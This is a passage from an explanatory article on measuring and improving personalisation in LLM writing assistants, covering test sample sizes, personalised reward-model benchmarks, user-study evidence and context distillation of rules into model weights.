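One user's data can confirm a large improvement within a week, but it is rarely enough to confirm a smaller one. If the error affects only supplier emails, and these are a fifth of what she sends, the test takes almost 200 days instead of 40. By then she may have changed her mind, and the model's supplier may have replaced it. With 50 cases per arm, the test would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, so finding no clear improvement wouldn't show that the repair had failed.

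Replaying saved requests through the system with and without the repair can reduce the number of requests needed for the test. If the repair fixes 12 per cent of requests and breaks 2 per cent, about 110 requests are enough to detect the improvement. This helps most with errors that a program can detect, because someone has to read both drafts to judge the rest.

Pooling users also speeds up the test, but cases from one person resemble each other. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests with plain written rules, violation rates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across three simulated users. If the company gives each user only one version, with ten cases per person and a correlation of 0.1 between cases from the same person, the test needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many cases, or about 370 per arm instead of 196. Letting every user try both versions in random order avoids most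 of this increase.

### What benchmarks of personal taste measure

A developer who can't collect hundreds of cases may want to rely on a published benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with criteria describing what the user wanted to know. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the criteria and another meant to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the personal criteria the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

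Without seeing the user's history, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer 72 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the topic. That score reflects how far one person's wishes overlap with general good sense. When given the user's criteria, the model picked the right answer 98 to 99 per cent of the time. It can therefore easily recognise a suitable answer once it is told what the user wants, which is a good reason to ask the manager why she made an edit.

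Ma, Gao and colleagues then tested whether higher accuracy on the benchmark predicts better answers. They used each of six reward models both to choose from 16 answers by a small language model and to train that model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 1 against the users' criteria. The small model scored 0.136 without a reward model.

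| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model also produced the best answers, but the least accurate one came second both times. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Ma, Gao and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor, and it beat two earlier benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the small margin of error they report for each accuracy figure, about three points, doesn't change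 that. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and two of them left the model worse than before training.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found a similarly weak link, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31, when reward models guided a language model during generation. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced nearly identical results. With a seven-billion-parameter model, retrieved examples of the user's preferences beat the best personalised reward model by about three points on ROUGE-1. A developer can use these benchmarks to reject a very poor scoring method, but not to tell which of two reasonable ones will lead to better emails for the manager.

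### Whether the scores agree with real users

Even the link to better answers relies on automated judges, and the evidence from real users is discouraging. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people judged personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases, although language models widely rated them as better. Reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with them.

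Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a personalised research assistant that did well in automated tests, then interviewed 21 researchers while they used it. The users were satisfied with 73 per cent of its output. Their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automated tests had missed, such as claiming that something true of one paper applied to all of a user's work. None of the four language models tested could predict which outputs users had liked any better than always guessing "satisfied" would.

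*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that an automated judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 90 per cent of the time. The annotators were graduate students working from the same written profiles as the judge, so the agreement shows that the judge applies a profile much as a stranger would. The user may still want something the profile doesn't mention.

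Simulated users have a similar limit. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, its rankings reproduced the participants' overall order of the four models. But it identified a participant's favourite only 32 per cent of the time when it held its own conversations, and 40 per cent when it read the participant's conversations. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. A simulation might therefore help a company compare methods for its whole staff, but it is a poor substitute for asking the manager. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) takes a more promising approach by checking its automated scorer against satisfaction ratings from the people who held the conversations.

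If recurrence doesn't fall, the developer can check whether the system inferred the wrong preference, applied it to the wrong request or used it badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common reason for doubtful inferences was overgeneralising, for example when a model decided that someone was learning French from one translation request. Language models also marked 20 to 40 per cent more attributes as relevant to a request than people did. Wrong inferences look repairable. In a test of 250, a small model trained on human judgements flagged unsupported inferences and sent them back for revision, which raised the share that people accepted from 58 to over 90 per cent.

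### When to promote rules into training

A rule should stay in the model's input until training offers a clear advantage. The developer can consider training a rule into the model when most users need it, it has lasted for several months and at least one change of model, and the developer can reliably check compliance. "Put the request first" might qualify if 35 of the 40 employees want it. The delivery policy should stay in the input because the company may change it.

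A long rule list strengthens the case for training. At 400 requests a day, a 6,250-token rule file adds 2.5 million input tokens daily. The model may also fail to follow some of the rules when there are so many. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an experiment in which 20 models had to follow between 10 and 500 rules at once, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point, then declined sharply. Most of a company's rules don't apply to a given email, so the developer should try selecting the relevant ones before training.

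**Context distillation** moves the effect of an instruction into the weights. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes the general method, in which a teacher model sees extra text and a student model learns to behave the same way without it. In the on-policy version, the student learns from its own drafts:

1. The student receives a request without the rule and writes a draft.
2. At each token, the teacher calculates what it would have written next, with the rule in its input.
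3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the student has written "Thanks" and assigns a probability of 40 per cent to an exclamation mark and 60 per cent to a full stop. The teacher, which is given the rule, assigns them 1 and 99 per cent. The KL divergence of the student from the teacher is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.01) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.99) ≈ 1.18. If training cuts the student's probability of an exclamation mark to 5 per cent, the divergence falls to 0.04.

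Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used this method to build optimised system prompts into a model. They report that it gave higher accuracy than other distillation methods and did less damage to unrelated abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to lessons extracted from a model's past interactions.

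Distillation needs requests but no new corrections, because the teacher provides the training signal. That makes it feasible for a company whose 200 corrections are far too few for full RLHF. But the student can only learn what the teacher does, so if the model breaks a rule in half its drafts even with the rule in its prompt, distillation will train it to do the same. In that case, the developer should generate several drafts per request and fine-tune on those that pass the check.

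After training, the developer removes the rule from the input and repeats the recurrence test, along with the unrelated tasks and a few requests where the rule shouldn't apply. A trained habit can spread beyond its intended setting, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The developer should keep the written rule and its check, so that the rule can be restored if the next model doesn't inherit the behaviour.
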